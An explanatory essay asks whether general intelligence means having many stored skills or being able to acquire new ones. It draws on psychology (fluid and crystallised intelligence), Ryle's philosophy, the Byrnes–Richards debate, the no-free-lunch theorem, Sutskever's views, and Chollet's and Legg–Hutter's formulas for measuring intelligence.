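# Is general intelligence knowing how to do things or figuring out how to do them?

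## What is the difference between knowing how to do something and figuring it out?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. Some people consider such a system general because it already has a very broad range of skills, others because it can learn a skill it lacks or build a tool that supplies it.

Predicting how a protein folds is a task on which the two views can differ. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive, so they would like to compute the shape from the sequence. Suppose someone gives an AI system a new sequence and asks for the shape. The system might produce it in one of four ways.

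A system asked to predict a protein's structure may already have the skill. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's sequence and outputs a predicted structure, and the program doesn't change in the process. A system without the skill may find AlphaFold, install it, put the sequence into the right format and read the result. It can then get predictions, but it is no better at making them itself. A system may also learn the skill by reading the papers, practising on proteins whose shapes biologists have measured, and correcting its mistakes. It could learn from the papers, for instance, that positions in the chain that vary together across related species probably touch in the folded shape. If no tool exists and no paper describes a method that works, the system may invent one. The example comes from *Response to Blake Richards*, an essay on AGI in which Steven Byrnes imagines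 a system that downloads AlphaFold or, if nobody has made it yet, sets about inventing it.

A stored skill is an ability that a system already has when it receives a task, however it acquired that ability. Skill acquisition is becoming able to do a task that the system could not do before. AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures counts as stored, despite its long training on known structures, because the training ended before it received the new sequence. Fetching a tool also relies mostly on stored skill, because the system already knows how to search for, install and run software and only has to learn how the particular program works. Learning to predict structures and inventing a method for predicting them are both skill acquisition.

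The difference between knowing how to do something and figuring it out is one of degree. Nobody invents a folding program without already being able to read, write code and do some chemistry, so acquiring a skill always relies on stored skills. Using a stored skill also always involves adapting it a little. The sequence in the example is new to AlphaFold, and a protein unlike anything in its training data requires more adaptation than one similar to a familiar protein. There is no obvious point at which adapting an old skill becomes gaining a new one. The distinction also depends on what counts as part of the system. If an engineer installed AlphaFold on the system's computer last week, one observer may say that the system has the skill and another that it has access to a tool. The predicted structure could be identical in all of these cases, so one cannot tell from it alone which ability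 produced it.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists have made a similar distinction about human ability since the 1940s. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, traces it to Donald Hebb, a psychologist who tested patients after surgeons had removed brain tissue to stop their epileptic seizures. Ordinary intelligence tests repeatedly failed to detect the damage. One man's score on the Stanford-Binet test rose from 83 to 94 after he lost both frontal lobes. Hebb came to think that an adult's score depends partly on a "store of solutions" from earlier in life, which can remain after the ability that produced it has declined. He argued that learning to solve a kind of problem takes more intellectual effort than solving further problems of the same kind. In 1942 he described the contrast as one between "capacity to develop new patterns of response and the functioning of those already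 developed".

Raymond Cattell, who had been looking for a test of general intelligence that culture and schooling would not distort, gave the two abilities the names still used, fluid and crystallised. His 1943 paper describes fluid ability as a general ability to perceive relations between any items, new or old. Crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that fluid ability originally built up and that no longer require fresh insight. Brown concludes from Cattell's and Hebb's letters that the idea was Hebb's and that Cattell renamed it. Cattell maintained in later writings that he had reached it independently.

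Present-day definitions are close to his. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) defines fluid intelligence as the use of deliberate procedures on novel problems that people cannot solve with earlier knowledge, and crystallised intelligence as the ability to understand and use the knowledge that a culture values. Testers usually measure fluid intelligence with puzzles about abstract figures and crystallised intelligence with factual questions.

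John Horn, Cattell's student, had a riddle that people can solve with either. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who remembers school algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients. They wear *x* shoes, half of the other 100 − *x* patients wear two shoes each, and the total is

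*x* + 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 = 100,

whatever *x* may be. A child who has never met algebra may notice instead that every barefoot patient pairs off with one who wears two shoes, so that the shoes average one per person. The algebra is crystallised and the child's argument is fluid, though the child needs some arithmetic and the algebraist still has to see how the story becomes an equation. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) makes the same point about many tasks in the laboratory and outside it, which need a mixture of both abilities.

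The best evidence that these are two distinct abilities is that they change differently with age. Gignac and Zajenkowski, in a study reported by Science in Poland, put the peak of fluid intelligence near age 20, with a marked decline across adulthood. Vocabulary, a standard measure of crystallised intelligence, keeps growing until people are in their 60s, according to earlier work reviewed in *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* (2026).

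Crystallised intelligence is one kind of stored skill. Fluid intelligence is close to skill acquisition but not the same. A child may solve a riddle by reasoning well, then forget the trick by evening and so acquire no skill. Learning to type takes months of drill but very little reasoning. Psychologists also test people without reference books, so the scores don't measure how well people can find a suitable tool for a task.

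Cattell proposed, in what is now called investment theory, that children build crystallised ability by using fluid ability to learn things such as a new language or long division. How much they build also depends on time, interest, memory and opportunity. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* (2021) cites the suggestion that children from well-off homes get more chances to invest their fluid ability. In a letter to Hebb in 1941, Cattell compared crystallised ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once reached. On this view, an adult's knowledge reflects how well they used to learn, and can exceed what they could relearn with their present fluid ability.

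The theory predicts that pupils who start a school year with more fluid ability will gain more crystallised ability by the end of it. Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, about a year apart, and found no significant effect. The pupils' liking for effortful thought, which psychologists call need for cognition, did not predict the gain either, alone or in combination with fluid ability. Most of the earlier studies in their review that had tested for an effect of fluid ability found one, but another found the opposite, and they judged the evidence from following people over time to be largely inconclusive. A year is a short period for testing a theory about lifelong development, and a study of a few hundred pupils could miss a modest effect.

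The influence may also run in both directions. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) sets out a rival model, mutualism, in which abilities such as vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow. It is well established that people who score high on one ability tend to score high on the other, but much less certain that the fluid ability produced the knowledge, as Cattell believed.

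### Ryle's "knowing how" and "knowing that"

Philosophers are more familiar with a different distinction that uses the words "knowing how". Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, contrasted knowing how to do something with knowing that something is the case. On his view, knowing how to swim is an ability, while knowing that Ithaca is in New York State is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. *Knowing How* (2001), by Stanley and Williamson, summarises this position and disputes it.

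Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the belief that people act intelligently only by first consulting some truth about how to act. His main argument is that this belief leads to a regress. Considering a rule is something a person can do well or badly. If doing anything well required considering a rule first, then considering that rule well would require considering another rule, and nobody would ever get started. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* credits to Carl Ginet, is that knowledge can guide people without their first contemplating it. People leaving a room use their knowledge of how the door opens when they turn the knob and push, but they don't rehearse any proposition about doors, so the regress does not begin.

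Ryle also doubted that any number of facts could add up to an ability. A swimming instructor might point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a true answer to how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Philosophers who think "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that" usually reply that the beginner knows the right fact, but not in the distinctively practical way that knowing how requires. Critics object that this practical way of knowing a fact is either obscure or just another name for the ability.

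Both sides are arguing about what an ability consists of, which leaves open whether a person already had it when the task arrived. A biochemist may know that positions in a protein which vary together tend to touch, and may also be skilled at modelling a structure. Ryle's distinction separates the fact from the skill. The distinction between stored skill and acquisition groups them together, because she has both before anyone gives her a sequence. She could also lack both and then acquire them.

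Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026) that Ryle gave "knowing how" and "knowing that" a technical sense to rebut the intellectualists, and that in everyday speech the phrases are often interchangeable. Her puppy has learned to sit on command, and we can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, and mean the same thing. Ryle also distinguished skill from mere habit by the skilled person's readiness to correct lapses and learn from other people's examples, so his "knowing how" already includes some figuring out. In the dispute over AGI, "knowing how" has the simpler sense of a stored skill.

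### Weights, training and context

Much of that dispute now concerns language models, and it is fairly easy to tell when a skill was stored in one. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by adding one piece to the text and then computing the next. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network, many billions of them in a large model.

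Training sets the weights. A training program runs the network on a passage of text, measures how far its prediction was from the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds adjust the weights further to favor answers that people or automatic checks have marked as good. After the developer releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed, so a conversation with one user doesn't change them for the next.

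The model's other source of information during use is its context, which is everything it can currently read: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents a user has pasted in, and the text it has just produced. Changing the context can greatly change what the model does without changing its weights, an effect researchers call in-context learning. The context has a limited size, and its contents are lost when the session ends unless the harness saves them. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

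When a language model is asked to fold a protein, the location of the ability depends on which of the four ways it uses. If the model already has the skill, the skill is in its weights. If it fetches AlphaFold, the harness downloads the program and puts its result into the context. If it reads papers, they are in the context too, and so is whatever it learns from them, since its weights are fixed. If it invents a folding program, that would be separate software, probably a neural network with its own weights, and would stay on the disk after the session ended.

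Cattell could treat an adult's knowledge as a sign of how well that person had once learned, because the same brain did the learning, now holds the knowledge, and can still learn. A language model gets its stored skills from training, which has normally ended by the time anyone uses the model. Learning something new from its context is a separate ability, and a large stock of skills isn't enough to show how well the model does it.

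## Why do some researchers define general intelligence as figuring things out?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, thinks a mind is general if it can work out how to do things it cannot yet do. He explained why in 2022 in *Response to Blake Richards*, after hearing Richards criticise the idea of AGI on a podcast. Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, had said that nobody would ever build a single system that could do everything people might want from it.

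Richards began with the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result. He explained that no learning algorithm can outperform all others on all tasks, so each must be good at some and bad at others, or mediocre at everything. If AGI means a system that is good at literally anything, it can't exist. But he added that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people care about.

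For those tasks, Richards relied on specialisation, arguing that whoever builds a system has to decide where it will "place its bets". Humans show that human-level breadth is possible, and he didn't rule out a somewhat broader machine. But he expected separate systems for separate fields, rather than one that could predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat with its owner about a grandmother's latest visit. This was partly because of how neural networks behaved at the time. Networks trained on language transferred what they had learned to other language tasks, but he had seen no convincing demonstration that they could transfer it to just anything. He still held this view in November 2023, when *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards* (Krohn, 2023), another interview, listed why the concept of AGI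 "isn't real" among its subjects.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first versions of the no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six of the eight and knows which were tasty. A learning algorithm has to use those six results to predict whether each of the other two is tasty.

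The two untasted bowls have four possible pairs of answers. Suppose all four are equally likely, whatever the first six bowls were like. The table shows how many answers each of two predictors gets right.

| True answers for the two bowls | Predictor that answers "tasty, tasty" | Predictor that answers "tasty, not tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Tasty, not tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Not tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 |
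| Not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two remaining predictors, which answer "not tasty, tasty" and "not tasty, not tasty", also average one right. How a predictor arrives at its answers makes no difference, so a careful statistical method, a coin toss and a rule that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in the data all average the same score.

The same reasoning works for any number of unseen cases. Let *f* be one possible assignment of right answers to all the cases, and let *L*(*A*, *f*) be the share of unseen cases that algorithm *A* gets wrong when *f* is the truth. Then, for every algorithm *A*,

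average of *L*(*A*, *f*) over all possible *f* = 1/2.

This is because, for any unseen case, half of the assignments that agree with the data so far give "yes" and half give "no". Whatever *A* answers, it is wrong in half of them. Since this is true of every unseen case, *A*'s average error rate over the unseen cases, across all these assignments, is also one half.

The result depends on the very strong assumption that every assignment has the same weight. Under that assumption, tasting six bowls gives no information about the other two. Byrnes (2022), in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, compares it to guessing a list of numbers made by rolling a die, where learning that the first roll was a nine doesn't help anyone guess the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who likewise concluded that the theorem describes a universe in which learning is impossible. They also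 think that Wolpert needed to justify weighting all assignments equally and never did.

Suppose instead that temperature helps predict whether oatmeal is tasty. All three hot bowls tried so far were tasty, all three cold ones were not, and one hot and one cold bowl remain. If each remaining bowl has a 90 per cent chance of following this pattern, predicting "tasty" for the hot bowl and "not tasty" for the cold one will give an average of 1.8 correct predictions out of two. Making the opposite predictions will give an average of 0.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption isn't met here.

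Part of the theorem survives without that assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that for any algorithm that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such learner therefore needs a prior, meaning something it brings to a task before any experience of it, and the prior will suit some worlds better than others. This doesn't prevent us from building a learner for our world. *What are the no free lunch theorems* points out that an AGI has to perform well in only one universe, whose physical laws give it plenty of structure to exploit. The situations in which it predicts terribly can be in universes that don't exist.

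Richards had already conceded that the theorem doesn't cover the tasks people care about, so his case depends on specialisation. Byrnes mainly disputes that part of the case.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes suspected that Richards, even when discussing machines as general as a human, was picturing a fancier version of GPT or AlphaFold, a trained model that either has a skill or lacks it. He asked readers to picture a very competent person instead, and then to reconsider Richards's list by asking whether one system could *build* separate systems for folding proteins, managing traffic, manufacturing new materials, and chatting about grandmothers. Byrnes thought it was no longer obvious that such a system can't exist.

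Byrnes used the example of John von Neumann, the mathematician who also did important work in physics, economics and computing. He asked whether the young von Neumann could build a first-rate program for predicting protein structures if he had all the literature on machine learning, biology, chemistry and physics, a cluster of computers, and 30 years. He also asked whether von Neumann could build a robot that directs traffic, given the literature on robotics and transport, a robotics laboratory and money for technicians. The third task was to build a factory that makes new materials, given the literature on chemical engineering and management and enough money to buy land and hire people. Byrnes answered "maybe" each time.

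Byrnes granted that skills such as predicting protein structures and directing traffic have nothing obvious in common. He described them as downstream of the work of figuring out what kind of system would solve a problem and then building it, which he thought was much the same in every field. As evidence, he suggested asking any successful startup founder to list everything they have had to figure out. He also argued that a computer could in principle carry out the same calculations as von Neumann's brain did when he was doing this work.

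Byrnes uses "general" as people do when they say that Boston has nice weather in general, which can be true even if some days are rainy. He doesn't mean "universal", as a mathematician would when calling a proof general, since a single counterexample would refute the proof. On this view, a system can be an AGI even if there are a few tasks it can never master. He also said that he saw no sharp line between such systems and ordinary trained models.

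A system might lack a talent it needs, such as writing advertisements. Byrnes replied that it could train another AI with that talent and ask it for help. Richards had already raised a similar possibility, that AI systems could be organised like human society, which is good at both art and science because it contains artists and scientists. But he wondered whether the result should be called an AGI. Byrnes had no doubt that it should. He considers a system that calls on tools and other AIs, and finds or builds new ones when those are not enough, to be the standard case of an AGI.

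He also expected machines to go well beyond von Neumann. An AI could copy itself and give each copy a different part of the project. He estimated that computer chips are about 10 million times as fast as the brain, so even a program 100,000 times worse than the brain at doing many things at once would think 100 times as fast. These are guesses about machines that nobody has built, and his main argument doesn't depend on them.

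### Is figuring things out a single ability?

The reply assumes that upstream work is much the same in every field, but the evidence for this is weak. Successful founders are a poor sample because people who can't figure out how to hire or price a product usually don't become successful founders. Much of what founders learn at one company also applies to the next. A founder starting a second company already knows how to raise money and read a contract, which is expertise in starting companies.

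A commenter on the reply doubted that figuring things out is anything more than reusing known methods. Faced with a new problem, the commenter tries a method that has worked on a similar one, then another if that fails. When no familiar method comes close, the commenter gathers examples, practises on them and returns to the problem. A language model might do much of this too. Given the genetic sequence of a horse virus and asked what one of its proteins does, the GPT of 2022 could name suitable analysis programs and describe how to run them, though it could not run them itself. Byrnes answered that it hardly matters whether GPT-3 counts as general, because he was concerned with systems that undoubtedly can do what von Neumann did. That is a fair point about the word "general", but in that answer Byrnes didn't explain what von Neumann would be doing that the commenter was not.

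If the commenter is right, upstream work is a set of stored skills, such as searching the literature, breaking a problem into parts, trying an idea on a small case first, and knowing when to ask an expert. Byrnes could accept this and keep most of his argument, because these skills would still be useful in every field. But he would have to give up any suggestion that figuring things out is independent of what a system knows.

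Some parts of upstream work also differ between fields. Designing a protein predictor requires a sense of which patterns in evolutionary data a network could use, while designing a traffic robot requires a sense of how drivers react to an unfamiliar signal. Someone may have one and completely lack the other. Similarly, according to *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, Richards didn't expect an AI that was really good at programming to be particularly good at manipulating people. A commenter there objected that language models had already shown strong potential for both. But a model may write both code and persuasive text because its training included plenty of each, so this is evidence of a broad range of skills and little evidence of how well the model would do in a field that was absent from its training.

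A direct test would take people or AI systems that have built something good in one field, give them the literature of another field, and measure how long they take to build something good there. Byrnes cites no such test. Psychologists find correlations between different mental abilities, which suggest that some of the ability is shared, but these correlations come mostly from tests that last minutes or hours, whereas the von Neumann example spans 30 years.

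Those 30 years are most of a career, long enough for von Neumann to become an expert on proteins through ordinary study and practice. He also gets a library that other people wrote and, in two of the three cases, money to hire people with skills he lacks. The example therefore shows at most that a brilliant person with plenty of help could eventually do any *one* of the projects. Richards had denied that a single system would do *all* of them, and a person who needs 30 years for each would need 90 for all three.

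Byrnes's AI could cover all the projects by being copied, with three copies each taking one and finishing together. By then, one copy would know a great deal about proteins and another about traffic, so the group would look somewhat like the society of specialists that Richards described. Whether to call that group one system or three is largely a question of wording. The two men disagree about who supplies a specialist when one is missing. Richards expected researchers to train separate systems for separate fields, whereas Byrnes expected the AI to notice the gap and fill it.

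### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The von Neumann example also has no time limit. A system that needs 30 years to master a new field and one that needs 30 days can both figure things out, but the difference would matter a great deal to users. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses speed as the only measure. Yann LeCun is one of the four researchers who wrote it, and Richards had said he shared LeCun's doubts about AGI.

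They sort definitions of AGI by whether the AI must already be able to *do* tasks or must be able to *learn* to do them. They also sort them by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks that humans can do, or only the important tasks that humans can do. Their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, belongs with the definitions that require learning. Such an AI can adapt to exceed humans at any task that humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills.

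Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless deny that humans are general. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and seeing, and people don't notice how much lies outside that range. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Ordinary computers beat him easily, and a program that can do so isn't especially hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

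Byrnes could use the same example to argue the opposite, since humans wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. If a mind's abilities include what it can build, then people have indirectly become extremely good at chess, just as von Neumann might become good at predicting protein structures. The chess example counts against human generality only if one considers the brain without its tools.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because, like an idealised computer, it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough, and that with a human lifetime and a human memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it shows only that human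 intelligence isn't universal. A system can be general in Byrnes's sense without being able to handle every possible problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument from limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, so a specialist should beat it at any one of them. They doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry would match the best protein specialist at predicting protein folding. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks may require conflicting changes to the same weights. But they also acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other, so energy spent on one isn't lost to the others. Richards and Byrnes disagree about how much learning different tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues also invoke the no-free-lunch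 theorem, but it can't settle that question for real-world tasks.

Specialisation, as Goldfeder and colleagues describe it, is also easier to reconcile with Byrnes's view than their title suggests. They want a system that can *become* a specialist quickly, and they would combine several specialists where a job requires it. By Byrnes's standard, a system that could adapt to beat humans at every human task would be general. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is only a dispute about words, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They think that calling humans general has led people to make imitating humans the goal, which they consider far too modest.

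These researchers prefer speed of adaptation partly because it seems easier to measure than a list of skills, which could grow forever. But someone still has to pick the new tasks, decide how good is good enough, and set how much computing power and outside help the system may use. Goldfeder and colleagues require that tasks outside the human range be useful, but don't say what counts as useful. A system that already knows nearly all of a task will also seem to learn it very fast, so measuring speed alone can make a large stock of skills look like a talent for acquiring them. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues call the closest to theirs, takes account of what the system knew beforehand.

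### Sutskever's fast learner

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, came to a similar view of the goal by thinking about how companies train language models. He explained it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives the interview's release date as 25 November 2025, by which time he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

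According to Sutskever, people began to speak of "general" AI in reaction to programs that could beat a world champion at chess but do nothing else. They wanted an AI that could do everything. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to offer one because more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once. He thinks the ideas of general AI and pre-training both overshot the target. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because any person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies instead on continual learning, or learning during use that lasts and builds up.

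Sutskever therefore imagines a superintelligence that is more like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who doesn't know very much yet. Its makers would release it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would then learn the job by trial and error. When Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can *learn* to do every job in the economy, rather than a finished mind that already knows how, Sutskever said yes.

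Byrnes, Sutskever, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe much the same machine, but Byrnes says that humans are general and the others say that they are not. They disagree because Sutskever uses "AGI" for a mind that already has all the skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues use "general" to mean something close to "universal". None of them would say that a person lacks general intelligence in Byrnes's sense just because they haven't studied medicine.

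Sutskever thinks such a learner is possible because people are examples of one. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring every turn of the wheel, because the teenager can already tell when the driving is going badly. Evolution may explain part of this. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with an excellent prior for both. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which our ancestors didn't need until very recently. Sutskever infers that humans probably have a better general method of learning, not just better priors for particular tasks.

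The inference is reasonable but far from certain. People may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as judging quantities or following a route, and they nearly always learn it from teachers and books that make it manageable for humans. Sutskever also said that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them. Three days after the interview came out, The Decoder (2025) reported his clarification that he expected larger models of the current kind to keep improving, but thought that "something important" would still be missing.

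Patel pointed out that a fast learner might not stay ignorant for long. Copies of one model could each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned, which human workers can't do. This would produce a single model that knew how to do every job, much like the finished mind that Sutskever had chosen not to aim for.

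## How can the ability to acquire skills be measured?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring how well a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand. He argued that developers can get a high test score by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it more training data. A high score may then reflect only that knowledge and data, and reveal little about how the system would cope with something new.

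His simplest example is a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar stored one and repeats its move. It barely generalises, yet with enough stored situations it could play superbly. Chollet thought the game-playing systems of his day had a similar weakness. OpenAI trained one of them, Five, on 45,000 years of play in the game Dota 2, and it beat top human players at a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

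People tend to trust scores because they are informative when the one being scored is a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and could presumably have learned many other things. This doesn't follow for a chess program, because its engineers may have done the learning. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He therefore wanted to measure the process that produces skills and account for what went into it.

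### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. A system first trains on a task, meeting a series of situations and getting feedback on its responses. It then produces a skill program, which an examiner freezes and tests on other situations from the same task. AlphaFold would be a skill program. The intelligent system would be whatever produced AlphaFold, and it is this system that Chollet's formula scores:

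*I* = average, over the tasks in the scope, of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *D* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to judge the system. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and the task value *ω* is how much the judge cares whether the system reaches that level. Tasks that don't matter to the judge have a value of zero.

A curriculum, *C*, is one possible course of training, with all its situations, responses and feedback. The sum Σ includes only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*). A system that learns the task only half the time therefore gets a lower score than one that always learns it. Better teaching also raises the score, because it makes successful curricula more likely.

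Chollet defines the other three quantities, generalisation difficulty *D*, priors *P* and experience *E*, by the lengths of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of something, written *H*, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string. *H*(*S* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* given *X*, so it measures how much of *S* is missing from *X*.

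Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough in the test, *B* the system before training, and *R* the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. Then

*D* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *B*) / *H*(*S*).

Generalisation difficulty is thus the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the original system and the simplest answer to the training examples. Chollet describes it as the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and his argument only works with the formula's version.

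Chollet gives an example with points on a line. In the training data, the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "true". The test point is −0.1, and the right answer is "true", so the rule fails. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded, but it is longer. A task is difficult in his sense when the simplest account of past examples leaves out information needed for new ones.

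Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *B*)] / *H*(*S*).

Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that knows a great deal about cookery has hardly any extra priors for chess.

Experience is the relevant information that the system gets from training. At each step, it is how much the new data could shorten the part of the solution that the system still lacks. Chollet adds up these amounts and divides the total by *H*(*S*). Repetition adds nothing to a fast learner's experience, because it has already absorbed the information. If a slow learner needs 100 steps to absorb what a fast one absorbs in ten, all 100 count as the slow learner's experience.

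### A worked example

Suppose that two AI systems, Sparse and Primed, learn a new card game to the same level of skill. Sparse starts with little relevant knowledge, while the developers of Primed have built in much of the strategy of a similar game. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Sparse has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, and Primed has priors of 0.7 and experience of 0.3. If both always succeed in learning the game, and its value and skill threshold are both set at 1, then

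Sparse: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.0

Primed: 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The ranking is what Chollet intended, but his definitions don't allow all of these numbers. If Primed already contains 0.7 of the solution, at most 0.3 can be missing, so its generalisation difficulty can't be 0.6. Difficulty depends on the system as well as the game and can't exceed about 1 − *P*.

Apart from lucky guesses, everything Sparse ends up knowing must come from its priors or its training. If it ends up with the entire shortest solution, its priors and experience must add up to at least about 1, so it needs experience of about 0.9. The total can be smaller only if Sparse reaches the required skill with a program quite unlike the shortest one, which Chollet allows.

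| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, original numbers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Primed, original numbers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sparse, corrected | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Primed, corrected | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 at most | 0.3 at most |

Sparse still scores at least twice as high. The correction also shows that prior knowledge can lower a score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by limiting the difficulty. If a system starts with the whole solution, the difficulty is about zero, and so is its score, however well it plays.

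### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a very different formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them concern an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Their measure of the intelligence of an agent *π* is

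*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the quantity that Chollet writes as *H*.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about 1/1,000,000. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply.

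Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score on this measure, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation does better, because it can pick up simple patterns in a great many environments. So the measure favours agents that adapt, but learning raises the score only through the reward it brings.

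*Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the explorer has earned 36 and the first agent about 90. The explorer takes the lead only after round 640, and by round 1,000 it is ahead by 936 to 900. Whether the exploration was worthwhile depends on how much later rewards count. In the paper's final definition, that is determined by how each environment's limited total reward is spread over time.

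In a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads, an agent that already knows the coins are biased earns more than one that has to discover it, because it can use that knowledge from the start. Chollet would count this knowledge as a prior, whereas Legg and Hutter count only the reward each agent earns.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a table succeeded in a wide range of environments, it would be highly intelligent by their definition, however it worked inside. They define an agent as a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. A learner and a table listing what that learner would do after every history are therefore the same agent, so the formula gives the same score whether the answers are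 figured out or stored.

### Can anyone calculate these scores?

No general procedure can find the shortest program for everything, so no one can calculate either formula exactly. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but a shorter one may exist. Chollet's formula is especially awkward because it divides one such unknown by the sum of others, so errors in estimating them could make the score too high or too low.

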